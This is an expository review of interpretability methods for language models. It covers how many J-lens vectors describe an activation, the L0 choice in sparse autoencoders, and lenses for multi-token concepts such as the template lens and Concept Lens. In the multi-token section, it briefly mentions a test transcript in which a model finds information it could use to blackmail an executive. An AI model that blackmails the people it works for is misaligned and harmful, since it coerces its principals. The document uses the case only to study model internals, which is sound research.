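With k = 1, "pet" is the best answer. Its inner product with the activation is 1.8/√2, or about 1.27, so it accounts for 1.62 of the activation's squared length of 1.64. With k = 2 there are two exact answers, and there is no geometric reason to prefer either. With k = 3 there are infinitely many, since any amount of "pet" from 0 to 1.13 works if "dog" and "cat" make up the difference. The same activation therefore contains one, two or three concepts depending on k, and for k = 2 which concepts it contains also depends on which answer the solver reaches.

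The error also depends on the vocabulary. Without a token for "pet", the best single vector would be "dog", which leaves an error of length 0.8. Adding "pet" to the vocabulary reduces the error for the same activation to 0.14.

### Cones and spans

The paper's text consistently requires nonnegative amounts, including in the appendix that formally defines the J-space. But the formula in that appendix is a union of linear spans, which allow negative amounts too. The appendix also measures an activation's distance to the J-space by projecting onto these spans.

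In the example, the span version adds a third exact answer for k = 2, which is 1.41 of "pet" minus 0.2 of "cat". Any two of the three vectors span the whole plane, so every activation would belong to the J-space. Under the cone version, only activations in the quarter of the plane where both numbers are zero or more belong to it. The two versions differ most on the opposite activation, (−1, −0.8). Under the span version with k = 1, "pet" still explains 98.8% of it, with an amount of −1.27. Under the cone version, the nearest point is zero, so the J-space component explains none of it.

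A negative amount is also hard to interpret. Adding the "cat" vector makes the model more likely to output "cat", so minus 0.2 of it might mean that the model is suppressing the word, or it might only offset an excess of the "pet" vector. Because the spans contain the cones, a J-space built from spans is at least as close to any activation, and its measured share would be equal or larger. Gurnee and colleagues specify nonnegative sums when they describe their measurements, so their counts presumably follow the cone version. Other researchers who use the appendix formula could get different numbers from the same activations.

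The formula is meant for comparing J-spaces built from different vocabularies or by different methods. Two such spaces count as close if they leave almost the same error on the activations the model actually produces, even if they share no vectors.

### Searching for a short sum

With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens and k = 25, the number of possible sets of vectors has 105 digits, so nobody can try them all. The researchers use gradient pursuit, which builds up one set step by step:

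1. Start with an empty set and treat the whole activation as the leftover.
2. Take the inner product of the leftover with every J-lens vector, and add the vector with the highest positive score to the set.
3. Adjust the amounts of all the vectors in the set to reduce the error, keeping every amount at zero or above.
4. Subtract the new sum from the activation to get a new leftover, and return to step 2 until the set has k vectors.

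Step 2 is essentially the Jacobian lens applied to the leftover instead of the activation. Once "football" is in the set, most of the evidence for "soccer" and "Football" disappears from the leftover, so near-duplicates rarely enter the set. Avoiding them is the main advantage over taking the top k tokens from a readout.

Gradient pursuit gets its name from step 3. *Comparison of some commonly used algorithms for sparse signal reconstruction* (2019) contrasts it with orthogonal matching pursuit, an older method that recalculates the best amounts each time a vector is added to the set. Gradient pursuit only moves the amounts in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and stops where the error along that direction is smallest. Each step takes less computation, but the amounts are approximate.

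In the example, the search first picks "pet" with an amount of 1.27, which leaves a remainder of (0.1, −0.1). "Dog" now scores 0.1 and "cat" scores −0.1, so "dog" joins the set. One gradient step sets its amount to 0.1, and further steps would approach the exact answer of 0.2 "dog" and 1.13 "pet". The search never tests the pair "dog" and "cat", even if earlier layers built the activation from those two. It goes wrong because it picks "pet" before the number of vectors is settled, and later steps can't replace it.

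Anthropic published no code for this part of the method, so others have written their own. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, first scale every vector to length one, so longer vectors have no advantage in step 2. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) solves step 3 with nonnegative least squares, which gives the best amounts for the chosen set. These versions can return different inventories for the same activation and k.

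### When a short sum is unique

A result in mathematics gives some protection against ambiguity. The Donoho–Elad theorem, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, review, guarantees that an exact sum is the only one of its size or smaller if

k < ½ (1 + 1/μ)

where μ is the largest overlap, or cosine similarity, between any two vectors. In the example μ is 0.71, so the right-hand side is 1.2 and the guarantee covers only k = 1. For GPT-2, the Welch bound puts the largest overlap at no less than 0.025. Even if its 50,257 directions were spread out perfectly, the guarantee would stop at k = 20.

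Real J-lens vectors overlap far more than that. Wang and Reid report a cosine similarity of 0.67 between the vectors for different months in Ouro-2.6B, a small open model. At that level the guarantee again covers only a single vector. Ostrow and colleagues offer a reason to expect overlap: each J-lens vector is a mixture of the directions whose effects remain after averaging over many contexts, and the vectors for different tokens can include the same directions.

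A particular set of 25 vectors may be the only answer even without the guarantee. But the theorem applies to exact sums, while a J-space component only approximates an activation. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concept Component Analysis* that with limited data and imperfect solvers, several short sums may fit equally well, and some may capture noise.

### The occupancy test

Gurnee and colleagues call k "somewhat arbitrary" and vary it through the paper, but usually keep it to 25 or less. They base this ceiling on a measurement they call occupancy. At each layer and position, they add J-lens vectors one at a time and record how much each addition improves the fit. They do the same with a control set of random directions of the same size. Occupancy is the number of vectors at which the next J-lens vector improves the fit less than the next random direction does.

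The control is necessary because even meaningless vectors improve the fit. Among 152,000 random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions, the best match for any activation typically explains about 0.4% of its squared length. The selection of a J-lens vector is evidence about the activation only if the vector explains more than that.

In Sonnet 4.5, occupancy is close to zero through the first third of the layers. It then rises to a plateau of about 25 active vectors, which lasts through the layers where the Jacobian lens gives meaningful readouts. The plateau is a median over positions, so many activations have more than 25 and many have fewer. The paper leaves open why the early values are low. Early activations may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens may be unable to find it there.

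The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the activations these vectors explain. With k set to each layer's median occupancy, the share explained beyond the random control never exceeded 10%. Variance here corresponds to squared length in the example, where a single vector explained nearly 99%. Real inventories are therefore much less complete, and even 25 vectors leave most of the activation undescribed. A separate experiment on verbal reports used k = 16 to split the vector for a single concept, and the J-space component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance.

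The choice of control probably affects the count. Activations favour some directions over others, and J-lens vectors might outperform random ones partly because they favour the same directions. For a different test, the same paper applied a random rotation to the J-lens vectors, which preserves all the overlaps among them. Rotated vectors would be a useful second control for occupancy, although the rotation would remove any alignment with the activations' favoured directions.

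### Whether k changes the conclusions

Wang and Reid repeated the decomposition with up to 50 vectors on three open models. Ouro-2.6B runs through its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 repeats a block of four layers 16 times. Qwen3.6-27B is a standard model with 64 layers.

| Model | Variance explained by 50 vectors | Share of that reached by 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.3% | 91% |
| Huginn-0125 | 10.2% | 63% |
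| Ouro-2.6B | 21.5% | 78% |

The curve of variance explained has no sharp bend near 25 vectors on any of the three models, though it should have one if 25 were a natural limit. On Qwen, the second 25 vectors add little, but on the other two models they add a good deal. Wang and Reid conclude that 25 is a convention on those two models and not a point of saturation. Their percentages can't be compared directly with the 10% figure for Sonnet 4.5, because only theirs include the variance that random directions would have explained.

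Wang and Reid also found that the search selects as many concepts as it is allowed, whether or not they are meaningful. On Qwen it chose vectors at every depth, including the early layers, where readouts are mostly noise. The only difference in those layers was that the amounts were tiny. They therefore count a concept as present only if its amount is at least 5% of the activation's length. This makes the counts more sensible but adds a second number to choose.

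Many comparisons give the same result across these choices. Wang and Reid asked Ouro which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. It correctly answered "lira", and over its later passes through the layers, "euro" appeared in fewer inventories and "Italy" in more. Both trends held for all 12 combinations of four values of k and three thresholds. Comparing the same concept at two points seems safer than reporting an absolute number, because any bias from k affects both measurements.

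Switching from pursuit to a plain readout changed the results more than varying k did. The average overlap between the inventories and the eight highest-ranked tokens at the same place was only 7 to 24% (shared tokens as a fraction of all the tokens in either list). Pairs of tokens that differed only in capitals or a plural ending appeared in 30 to 37% of the plain readouts and in at most 0.3% of the inventories. The method also affected a finding on a question about the largest land animal. The plain readouts suggested that concepts the model never put into words faded in Qwen's last layers, compared with the words it did use, but with pursuit their share stayed level or rose. The fading came from competition for the eight slots in the readout and did not appear in the activation itself.

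Two other papers varied k in experiments of their own:

- *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) exchanged either the J-space component or the rest of an activation and measured how often the model gave an accepting answer. With k anywhere from 5 to 200, exchanging the J-space component left the rate at 45 to 47%, about where it started, and exchanging the rest took it to zero.
- *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) checked a finding about the depletion of the J-space with k at 5, 15 and 25. It held at all three on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, but failed at 5 on the 2-billion-parameter one. The researchers stopped at 25 because most of their categories have fewer than 25 animals.

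The number of vectors can matter a great deal when researchers remove concepts instead of counting them. Wang and Reid removed the direction of one relevant concept on Ouro's second pass through its layers, and all 42 answers that had been correct stayed correct. A researcher who tested only one direction would have concluded that this part of the computation didn't matter. But when they removed the ten leading vectors of the inventory at the same place, only 6 answers stayed correct. Removing ten random token directions throughout the later passes left 37 correct.

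### How many words fit

Gurnee and colleagues ran a separate experiment to find out how many distinct items the J-space can hold, since an active vector is not the same thing as an idea. They gave the model comma-separated lists of 80 words and applied the Jacobian lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it was among the 25 highest-ranked tokens at any layer with meaningful readouts. This cutoff refers to token ranks in a readout and is separate from the 25 vectors in the occupancy test.

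When the words in the list were unrelated, about six of those read so far were present at any comma. This number stayed level as the list went on, with the most recent few words replacing earlier ones. It is a total over many layers, and only one or two of the words were present at any single layer.

Lists from a single category gave a different result. After just the word "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Within the first few items of a single-category list, nearly all 80 words counted as present, including dozens that the model could not have been remembering because it had not reached them yet. The researchers conclude that the model was representing the shared category, and that this representation was a combination of the J-lens vectors for the category's members.

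One idea can therefore take up many vectors. In the earlier example, if the vocabulary had no token for "pet", an activation pointing halfway between "dog" and "cat" would need both vectors to represent a single concept. With "pet" in the vocabulary and k = 1, the "pet" vector alone would stand in for both "dog" and "cat". So the occupancy figure of 25 could be too high or too low as a count of ideas, and the list experiment suggests that it is much too high for unrelated items. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda also thinks it highly unlikely that concepts and tokens correspond one to one, and regards the J-space as an approximation to the model's real working memory.

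The list experiment has its own measurement problem. Each readout counts only the top 25 words, so 80 words can be present only if they are spread over at least four layers. A word can also drop out of the top 25 because other words overtook it, even if the activation represents it as strongly as before. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) points out the same effect in sparse autoencoders with a fixed number of active features, where a new feature can switch on only if another switches off.

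Even so, some of the displacement is probably real. Gurnee and colleagues got the same overall pattern with other cutoffs. When they listed eight animals and then a series of colours, the first colour alone pushed most of the animals out of the readout, but in lists from a single category, words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them. If the passage of tokens alone were removing words, both kinds of list should have lost them at about the same rate.

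Wang and Reid ran a similar test with lists of four 20-word blocks, and counted the retained words in three ways:

| Model | Rank in the readout | Pursuit with k = 25, any amount | Pursuit with k = 25, at least 5% of the activation's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Huginn-0125 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.8 |

For Qwen, the estimate ranges from 0.1 to 2 words for the same activations. The largest of the three models is much bigger than the other two but scores lowest in every column, so Wang and Reid reason that the test measures how much the lens can extract, not how much the model retains. They compare their figures with "about 25" words in the original study, but 25 was the number of active vectors. The original study's count for unrelated words was about six, so the gap between the studies is much smaller than that comparison suggests.

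### The same choice in sparse autoencoders

Researchers have studied a version of this problem for longer in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn their directions from data. Developers of an SAE have to choose L0, the average number of features active per token, and a bad choice changes what the features mean. Nanda notes that the Jacobian lens requires fewer such choices. With a J-space, k affects only which vectors the search selects, because the model and the fitting text have already fixed the vectors themselves.

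Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated this with artificial data whose true features they knew. They used five perpendicular features, with an average of two active at a time, and made the fifth tend to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It drifted away from that solution, and its directions for the first four features each took on some of the fifth. When they reversed the correlation, those four directions took on a negative amount of the fifth instead.

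The cause is the same as in the example with "pet". If "dog" and "cat" often occur together and the SAE can use only one feature, a direction between them fits the data better than either alone, so training rewards the mixture. In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 5 reached a reconstruction error of 2.73. The correct features, held to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Anyone choosing between the two by reconstruction error would have picked the incorrect features.

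Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but it did less damage than setting it too low. Many features were still correct at an L0 of 18, while every feature was affected at 5. Lowering L0 during training from 20 to the correct 11 led to the right features, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not fully repair the mixed features.

Nobody knows the right number for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it indirectly from the average overlap between the learned directions, which rises when features contain parts of one another. On Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the overlap jumped once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs were also best at detecting labelled concepts around that point. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, which would be too low by this measure. The overlap is better for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one, since on Gemma it was almost the same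 across a wide range of values. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

The figures of 200 for SAEs and 25 for the J-space are compatible because an SAE is meant to account for the entire activation, including grammar and other routine information, while the 25 J-lens vectors account for less than a tenth of it.

However, allowing more active features per token can make rare features less stable. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features that are active on a passage stay active when someone rewords it. The SAEs, trained on GPT-2, kept the k highest-scoring features for each token. As k rose from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare feature stayed active after rewording fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though reconstruction improved. Changing the total number of available features made almost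 no difference.

This happens because, with a larger k, the last features selected have scores very close to those of the first ones excluded, so a small change in wording can reverse their order. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out after rewording, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. Gradient pursuit also has a cutoff, so the last few entries in an inventory of 25 are probably the least reliable.

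Some of these results favor more active features, while others show a drawback to them. They come from different models and tests, so both could be right, and the best setting may depend on what the features are for. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAEs of the same size with different L0 values on Gemma-2-2B. They suppressed one concept at a time and calculated how much further accuracy fell on that concept than on the others. Raising L0 from 116 to 285 improved this score from 0.22 to 0.38 for parts of speech, but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.21 for emotions.

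Another option is to let the number vary by input. *SoftSAE* (2026) presents an SAE that learns how many features to use for each input, with more for complex inputs and fewer for simple ones, though this requires extra computation. The size of a J-space inventory could also vary, by applying the occupancy test at each position and stopping where J-lens vectors no longer do better than random ones. Simple activations would then get short inventories instead of always filling 25 places.

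## Concepts that take several tokens, such as "blackmail" and "black hole"

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues apply the Jacobian lens at the point in a test transcript where a model comes across information it could use to blackmail an executive. They report "black" and "ext" as the top entries. Readers who know the scenario can complete these to "blackmail" and probably "extortion", but others might well take "black" for a colour.

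The lens can't return "blackmail" because it has one direction per token and the word takes more than one. Words can split in arbitrary places. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". "Hawaii" takes two tokens with a capital letter and four without.

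### Why the pieces don't add up to the word

The J-lens vector for a token is a row of W_U J, and W_U has no row for "blackmail". An obvious repair is to add or average the vectors of the word's tokens. But addition ignores order, as Gong, Huang and Wang point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*:

v(black) + v(hole) = v(hole) + v(black)

Adding token vectors ignores their order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector. Phrases that share a token also become hard to tell apart. If the vectors for "black", "hole" and "coffee" were perpendicular and of equal length, the sums for "black hole" and "black coffee" would have a cosine similarity of 0.5, although the two concepts have almost nothing in common.

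The tokens in a word often have unrelated meanings. Feucht and colleagues give the example of "patrolling", which consists of "pat" and "rolling". An average of those two tokens' vectors would represent touching and turning. Gurnee and colleagues tried averaging the Jacobian lens's scores over a word's tokens, but this did not improve the readouts.

*Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) preserves token order by treating each word as a frame, an ordered sequence of vectors, one per token. "Meat", "meatless" and "meatball" therefore have different frames even though they share tokens. The paper represents a broader concept as the average of the frames of words that share it, and steers a model's writing by picking, from the most likely next tokens, those that best fit the concept. This worked on models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Phi 3 and Qwen-2-VL families. However, a lens reads a single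 activation and needs a single direction. The frame of a two-token word contains two vectors, so it doesn't directly supply that direction.

Another option is to compute a gradient for the whole word, as the Jacobian lens does for a token. The probability of a two-token word is a product:

P(blackmail) = P(black) × P(mail, given black)

Suppose a model gives "black" a probability of 2% as the next token and, once "black" is added to the passage, gives "mail" a probability of 50%. The probability of "blackmail" is then 1%. A single run of the model is enough to measure how a small push to an activation changes the 2%. Measuring how the push changes the 50% requires a second run with "black" added to the passage, because the model computes the probability of "mail" after "black" only when "black" is in its input.

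Gurnee and colleagues say the Jacobian lens is hard to extend to words or phrases of several tokens because computing the gradient for one generally requires sampling its first tokens. The ordinary lens doesn't need this sampling. It computes all token scores from the same final activation, so one matrix per layer covers the entire vocabulary, but each longer word would need separate runs.

### How models assemble words from fragments

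A lens for whole words makes sense only if the model represents whole words somewhere. Well before the Jacobian lens, researchers found evidence that models do, mostly by studying how they process words split into several tokens.

Feucht and colleagues trained probes on two Llama models to recover nearby tokens from an activation. At most positions, the probes could recover the current token and often the one before it. At the last token of a multi-token name or word, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", their accuracy fell sharply within the early layers. Feucht and colleagues interpret this loss of token information as a sign that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole.

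They also tried to use erasure to list the words a model treats as units. From 500 Wikipedia articles, they recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b. Multi-token words or names made up 45% of these sequences, but covered under 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names. Erasure is therefore a useful sign that a model combines tokens into words, but a poor way to find out which words it knows.

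Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *From Tokens to Words*. They inserted the activation at a word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With activations from layers 5 to 7 of Llama2-7B, the model wrote the complete word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. For 77% of the multi-token words, the activation from at least one layer worked. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's inner lexicon may not include the other 23%.

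In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that have their own token into pieces and measured how closely the activation at the last piece came to resemble the activation for the intact word. "Poor", split into "po" and "or", reached a cosine similarity of 0.91 near the end of Llama 2-7B, while "error", split into "err" and "or", reached only 0.48.

They then copied parts of the computation from successful runs into failed ones. When two words shared their last piece, copying the output of the second layer's attention block closed 53% of the gap. When the words shared their first piece, copying the attention output closed only 1%, but copying that layer's processing block output closed 53%. So attention brings information about the earlier piece to the last position, and the processing block combines it with the piece already there. Attention and processing blocks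 have these same roles in all twelve models they tested, though the process takes one to five layers in some models and five to ten in others.

These experiments make it likely that a model can hold "blackmail" as one vector. But Busigin and Pinter could test only words that have their own token, because only those have an intact version to compare with. Also, in all three studies the model had just read the word, whereas a lens is meant to find concepts the model has worked out itself. The vector at the end of a word in the prompt might differ from the vector for the same concept in an unspoken step of reasoning.

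### The template lens

Gurnee and colleagues avoid the phrase gradient with the template lens, which derives a word's direction from activations that come just before it:

1. They draw up a list of about 12,700 common words.
2. For each word, Claude writes short passages that lead up to it and stop just before it would appear. The passages vary in topic and style and never contain the word.
3. They run the model on these passages and average the activations at the final position, which gives a mean activation for each word at each layer.
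4. They subtract the mean over all the words (centring) and adjust for how much activations normally vary in each direction (whitening).

With μ_w for the mean activation before the word w, the direction at a given layer is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations over the full set of passages. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. To read an activation, the researchers rank each word w by the activation's inner product with t_w, without using the unembedding matrix.

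The template needs whitening because some directions vary a lot in any text. Suppose each activation consists of two independent numbers, with variances of 100 and 1. Suppose also that the mean before "blackmail" differs from the overall mean by (5, 1). The first difference is larger, but it is only half a standard deviation, while the second is a full one. Dividing each difference by its variance gives (0.05, 1), so the template gives 20 times as much weight to the second number, which separates the "blackmail" passages better.

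The template also depends on the complete word. Passages that lead up to "blackmail" may have the same next token as passages that lead up to "blackboard", but they are about different things, so their mean activations differ.

### The argument from Stein's lemma

It isn't obvious that an average of activations should have anything to do with a gradient. Gurnee and colleagues link the two with Stein's lemma. If x follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and g is a differentiable function, then

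E[ ∇g(x) ] = Σ⁻¹ E[ g(x) (x − μ) ]

where E denotes an average over x. The left side is the average gradient of g. The right side contains no gradient at all, only the values of g. In one dimension, suppose g(x) = 0.1 + 0.02x and x has mean 0 and variance 4. The average slope is 0.02. On the right, the average of g(x) times x is 0.02 × 4 = 0.08, and dividing by the variance of 4 gives 0.02 again.

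For the template lens, x is the activation and g(x) is the probability that the text continues with w. The left side is then the average effect of a small push on the chance of saying w, which is close to what the Jacobian lens measures for a single token. On the right, activations count for more the likelier they make w. Their weighted average is the mean activation before w, so the right side works out as

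P(w) × Σ⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

This is the template without its λ term, apart from the factor P(w), which changes the length but not the direction. Passages that lead up to "blackmail" take the place of the gradient, so there is no need to sample the word's first tokens.

The lemma's conditions do not hold exactly. Activations are not Gaussian, a problem that also affects the link Yan and colleagues draw between the Jacobian lens and linear fits. The probability of w also depends on activations at other positions, not only on x. The two lenses also measure different things, since the template lens uses passages that all stop right before w, while the Jacobian lens includes effects on later tokens. The argument is a reason to try the template lens, but only experiments can show how well it works.

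### Tests of the template lens

On the blackmail transcript, the template lens returns "blackmail" where the Jacobian lens returns "black" and "ext". On a question whose unstated middle step is photosynthesis, the template lens ranks "photosynthesis" first, while the Jacobian lens's closest result is "phot".

For a larger comparison, Gurnee and colleagues wrote 126 multi-step prompts with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens. They counted how often each lens ranked the concept in its top ten. The Jacobian lens did well on single-token concepts but got sharply worse as the concepts grew longer. The template lens performed about the same at every length.

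Swaps gave the same pattern. The model answers "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the "Tchaikovsky" template for the "Beethoven" template changes the answer to "German", and the reverse swap works on a question about Beethoven. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", produces neither change. Over 112 pairs, 53 with single-token concepts and 59 with longer ones, J-lens swaps succeeded much less often on the longer concepts, while template-lens swaps showed no such drop.

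The samples are small. If the 126 prompts divide evenly among the four lengths, each length has about 31, and a success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. That is precise enough to establish a sharp drop but not to rank the two lenses on single-token concepts, where their order depends on the test. On the new prompts, the template lens was slightly worse at readouts and somewhat better at swaps, but on 50 older prompts it was better at readouts and worse at swaps.

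Gurnee and colleagues also list several faults:

- In early layers, the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, like the tuned lens, because it too fits a linear predictor of the model's output.
- At the final layer, where the model has nearly settled on its next word, that word is in the template lens's top ten only 67% of the time. This figure already leaves out words that are missing from the list.
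- A few words rank high on many transcripts that have nothing to do with them. The researchers simply delete these words from the list, which they admit is not a principled solution.
- Someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, or several million for the entire list.

The third fault matters most to someone reading an unfamiliar transcript. A word that appears everywhere is easy to spot after many readouts, but in a single readout it looks like a finding.

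Others have built template lenses for Qwen3.6-27B. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes one with 13,174 entries, such as "ice cream" and "New Zealand", and a larger version with 557 more phrases. *Template lens*, a separate release, reports that a 12-word pilot reproduced the comparison by token length. The pilot is weak evidence about a full-sized list, because a word can easily rank high among so few.

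### How Concept Lens works

Gong, Huang and Wang's Concept Lens uses the model under study to generate candidate phrases for each prompt, then checks each phrase against the activation, so it does not need a fixed list.

In the first stage, proposing, the method chooses up to 60 of the top 100 tokens in the Jacobian lens's readout as possible beginnings of a phrase. It then shows the model the original prompt, followed by a statement that a model reading this text "will think a concept", and then one of the tokens. The model completes the phrase, which can have at most four tokens. The method keeps at most 25 candidates at each layer. For example, on a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, "black" ranks eighth at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, and "black hole" is one of the resulting candidates.

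The second stage, scoring, gives each candidate a direction. The method inserts the candidate C into a fixed text that asks the model to remember a concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. It collects activations from the sentence about France. Only the candidate ever changes, so once the usual activation at each position has been subtracted, what remains should be the trace that the candidate left:

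v_C = sum over positions t of α_t × ( h_t(C) − μ_t )

Here h_t(C) is the activation at position t, μ_t is the average activation at that position over a set of calibration words, and the weights α_t add up to one. Gong, Huang and Wang set the weights using 300 single-token words whose J-lens vectors they already knew, giving more weight to positions that matched those vectors better. Because the model processes the candidate's words in order, "black hole" and "hole black" produce different activations and therefore different directions.

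The method computes v_C at one layer. To read another layer, it finds the vector there that, according to the Jacobian lens, has nearly the same effect on the final layer as v_C. The score measures how closely this vector's effect matches the activation's effect in direction. Single tokens are scored on the same scale, so words and phrases can be ranked together. A candidate's score does not depend on the probability with which the model proposed it.

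The researchers tested whether these directions preserve a word's identity by splitting 500 single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". They derived a direction from the pieces and looked for the closest of the 500 original J-lens vectors. The closest vector was the right word's in 98.0 to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. When they used the average of the two pieces' vectors instead, the match was right in 23 to 67% of cases.

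The test is fairly easy to pass, because the right vector only has to be closer than 499 others. In a related check with the R-lens on three models, the median cosine similarity between the derived directions and the tokens' own directions was 0.34 to 0.45, so a direction can identify a word without closely matching its vector. The tested words also all have their own token, as in Busigin and Pinter's experiments, and a model may have a better-formed representation of "airport" than of a rare phrase.

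### Results on 2,400 prompts

For the main test, GPT-5.5 wrote 2,400 unfinished sentences, each of which describes a concept without naming it and stops just before giving one of its properties. The hidden concepts take two to four tokens and range from "blackmail" to names of people and organisations. A method succeeds if it ranks the concept among its top ten at any layer in a middle band, which spans 26 to 52 layers depending on the model. The researchers ran Concept Lens with both the Jacobian lens and the R-lens. They also built their own template lens with 38,400 entries, three times as many as in the original design. The last three columns show the results when the researchers added the right concept to the candidates. All figures are percentages.

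| Model | Concept Lens (J-lens) | Concept Lens (R-lens) | Template lens | J-lens, concept supplied | R-lens, concept supplied | Template lens, concept supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 61.9 | 19.9 | 91.9 | 95.9 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4 | 52.6 | 22.2 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 98.8 | 90.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1 | 40.3 | 21.9 | 80.2 | 90.6 | 78.6 |
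| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5 | 61.8 | 23.5 | 83.3 | 81.8 | 80.8 |
| Average | 36.6 | 54.5 | 21.7 | 89.0 | 89.9 | 74.0 |

Most of the template lens's deficit comes from its list, which contains only 25.7% of the concepts. When a concept is on the list, the template lens ranks it in the top ten 77 to 91% of the time. The list came from a dictionary database, and more than a quarter of the test concepts are people, characters or organisations, so a list with more names would probably have narrowed the gap. The advantage in scoring is much smaller on the larger models. On Llama-3.3-70B, all three methods are within three points of one another when the concept is supplied.

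The need to propose candidate phrases also limits Concept Lens. With the Jacobian lens, the right phrase was among the candidates for only 30 to 56% of prompts. The main difficulty is finding the first token, because a model given the prompt and the correct first token completes the phrase correctly 89.9% of the time.

Counting success at any layer is generous, as it was for single tokens, because someone who doesn't know the answer also doesn't know which layer to trust. At one layer of Qwen3.6-27B, Concept Lens found the concept for 1.1% of prompts with the Jacobian lens and 2.8% with the R-lens. The oracle lens, a trained model that describes activations in free text, mentioned it for 2.2%. All three figures understate what the methods can do, because this layer is just before the depth where the model's readouts become informative.

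Concept Lens is quick to set up if a Jacobian lens already exists. Calibrating it for Qwen3.6-27B takes at most 0.1 hours on an A100 processor, compared with 20 to 30 hours and $1,500 to $2,000 in fees for the template lens. However, reading a prompt takes longer, about 4.4 seconds for 52 layers instead of 0.6 seconds.

### How much comes from the prompt

The proposing stage receives the text of the prompt. A description of an object whose gravity traps light practically defines a black hole, so a model could suggest the phrase without any information from the activation. Concept Lens might then be inferring the concept from the prompt instead of reading the model's internal state.

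Gong, Huang and Wang ran several controls. In one, they removed the lens's clue and let the model propose candidates from the prompt alone. In another, they took the prompts for which this produced the right concept and ranked that concept against the other candidates and the full vocabulary, once by agreement with the activation and once by how probable each phrase was as a continuation of the text. The table gives the results with the R-lens, in percent.

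| Model | Concept proposed, with lens clue | Concept proposed, prompt alone | In top ten, ranked by activation | In top ten, ranked by text probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.6 | 43.0 | 98.3 | 70.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.8 | 43.7 | 86.6 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.6 | 51.3 | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.0 | 61.7 | 88.2 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.5 | 70.6 | 90.0 | 88.1 |

The prompt supplies a large share of the candidates. On four models, the prompt alone yields between two-thirds and nine-tenths as many correct proposals as the full method. On Qwen3.6-27B, adding the lens's clue reduces the number of correct proposals, perhaps because the model must then start from tokens that don't begin the right phrase.

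Ranking by activation is clearly better than ranking by text probability on the two smallest models, but only two to four points better on the others. Even this small lead is uncertain, because the activation ranking takes the best result from dozens of layers, while text probability gives only one result. When only first place counts, text probability did better on Qwen3-14B, with 32.7% against 20.1%.

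These controls don't show whether the score depends on the activation. To test this, the researchers paired prompts that ask for the same property of different concepts, then swapped the activations while keeping the candidates and their directions fixed. The prompt's concept was in the top ten for 61 to 87% of prompts with the right activation, but for only 1 to 10% with the partner's. With the right activation, the prompt's own concept also scored higher than its partner's 93 to 99% of the time. The ranking therefore does depend on the activation, and plausibility alone does not give a phrase a high score.

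At the end of the prompt about a black hole, the activation probably still carries traces of "gravity" and "light". The direction for "black hole" may well overlap with those traces, since the concept is associated with both words. In that case the activation would align with "black hole" even if the model had never worked out the answer. A harder test would pair prompts that use nearly the same words but imply different concepts. Gong, Huang and Wang acknowledge that the model may not represent the concepts their prompts call for.

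They also examined 37 pairs of concepts that begin with the same token, so the first token can't distinguish them. Concept Lens told both members apart in 19 to 26 pairs, depending on the model, while guessing would succeed in about nine. The average of the tokens' vectors succeeded in 7 pairs on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B but in 18 on Llama-3.1-8B, where Concept Lens managed 22. The derived directions therefore contain information beyond the first token, though on Llama-3.1-8B they are only slightly better than the average.

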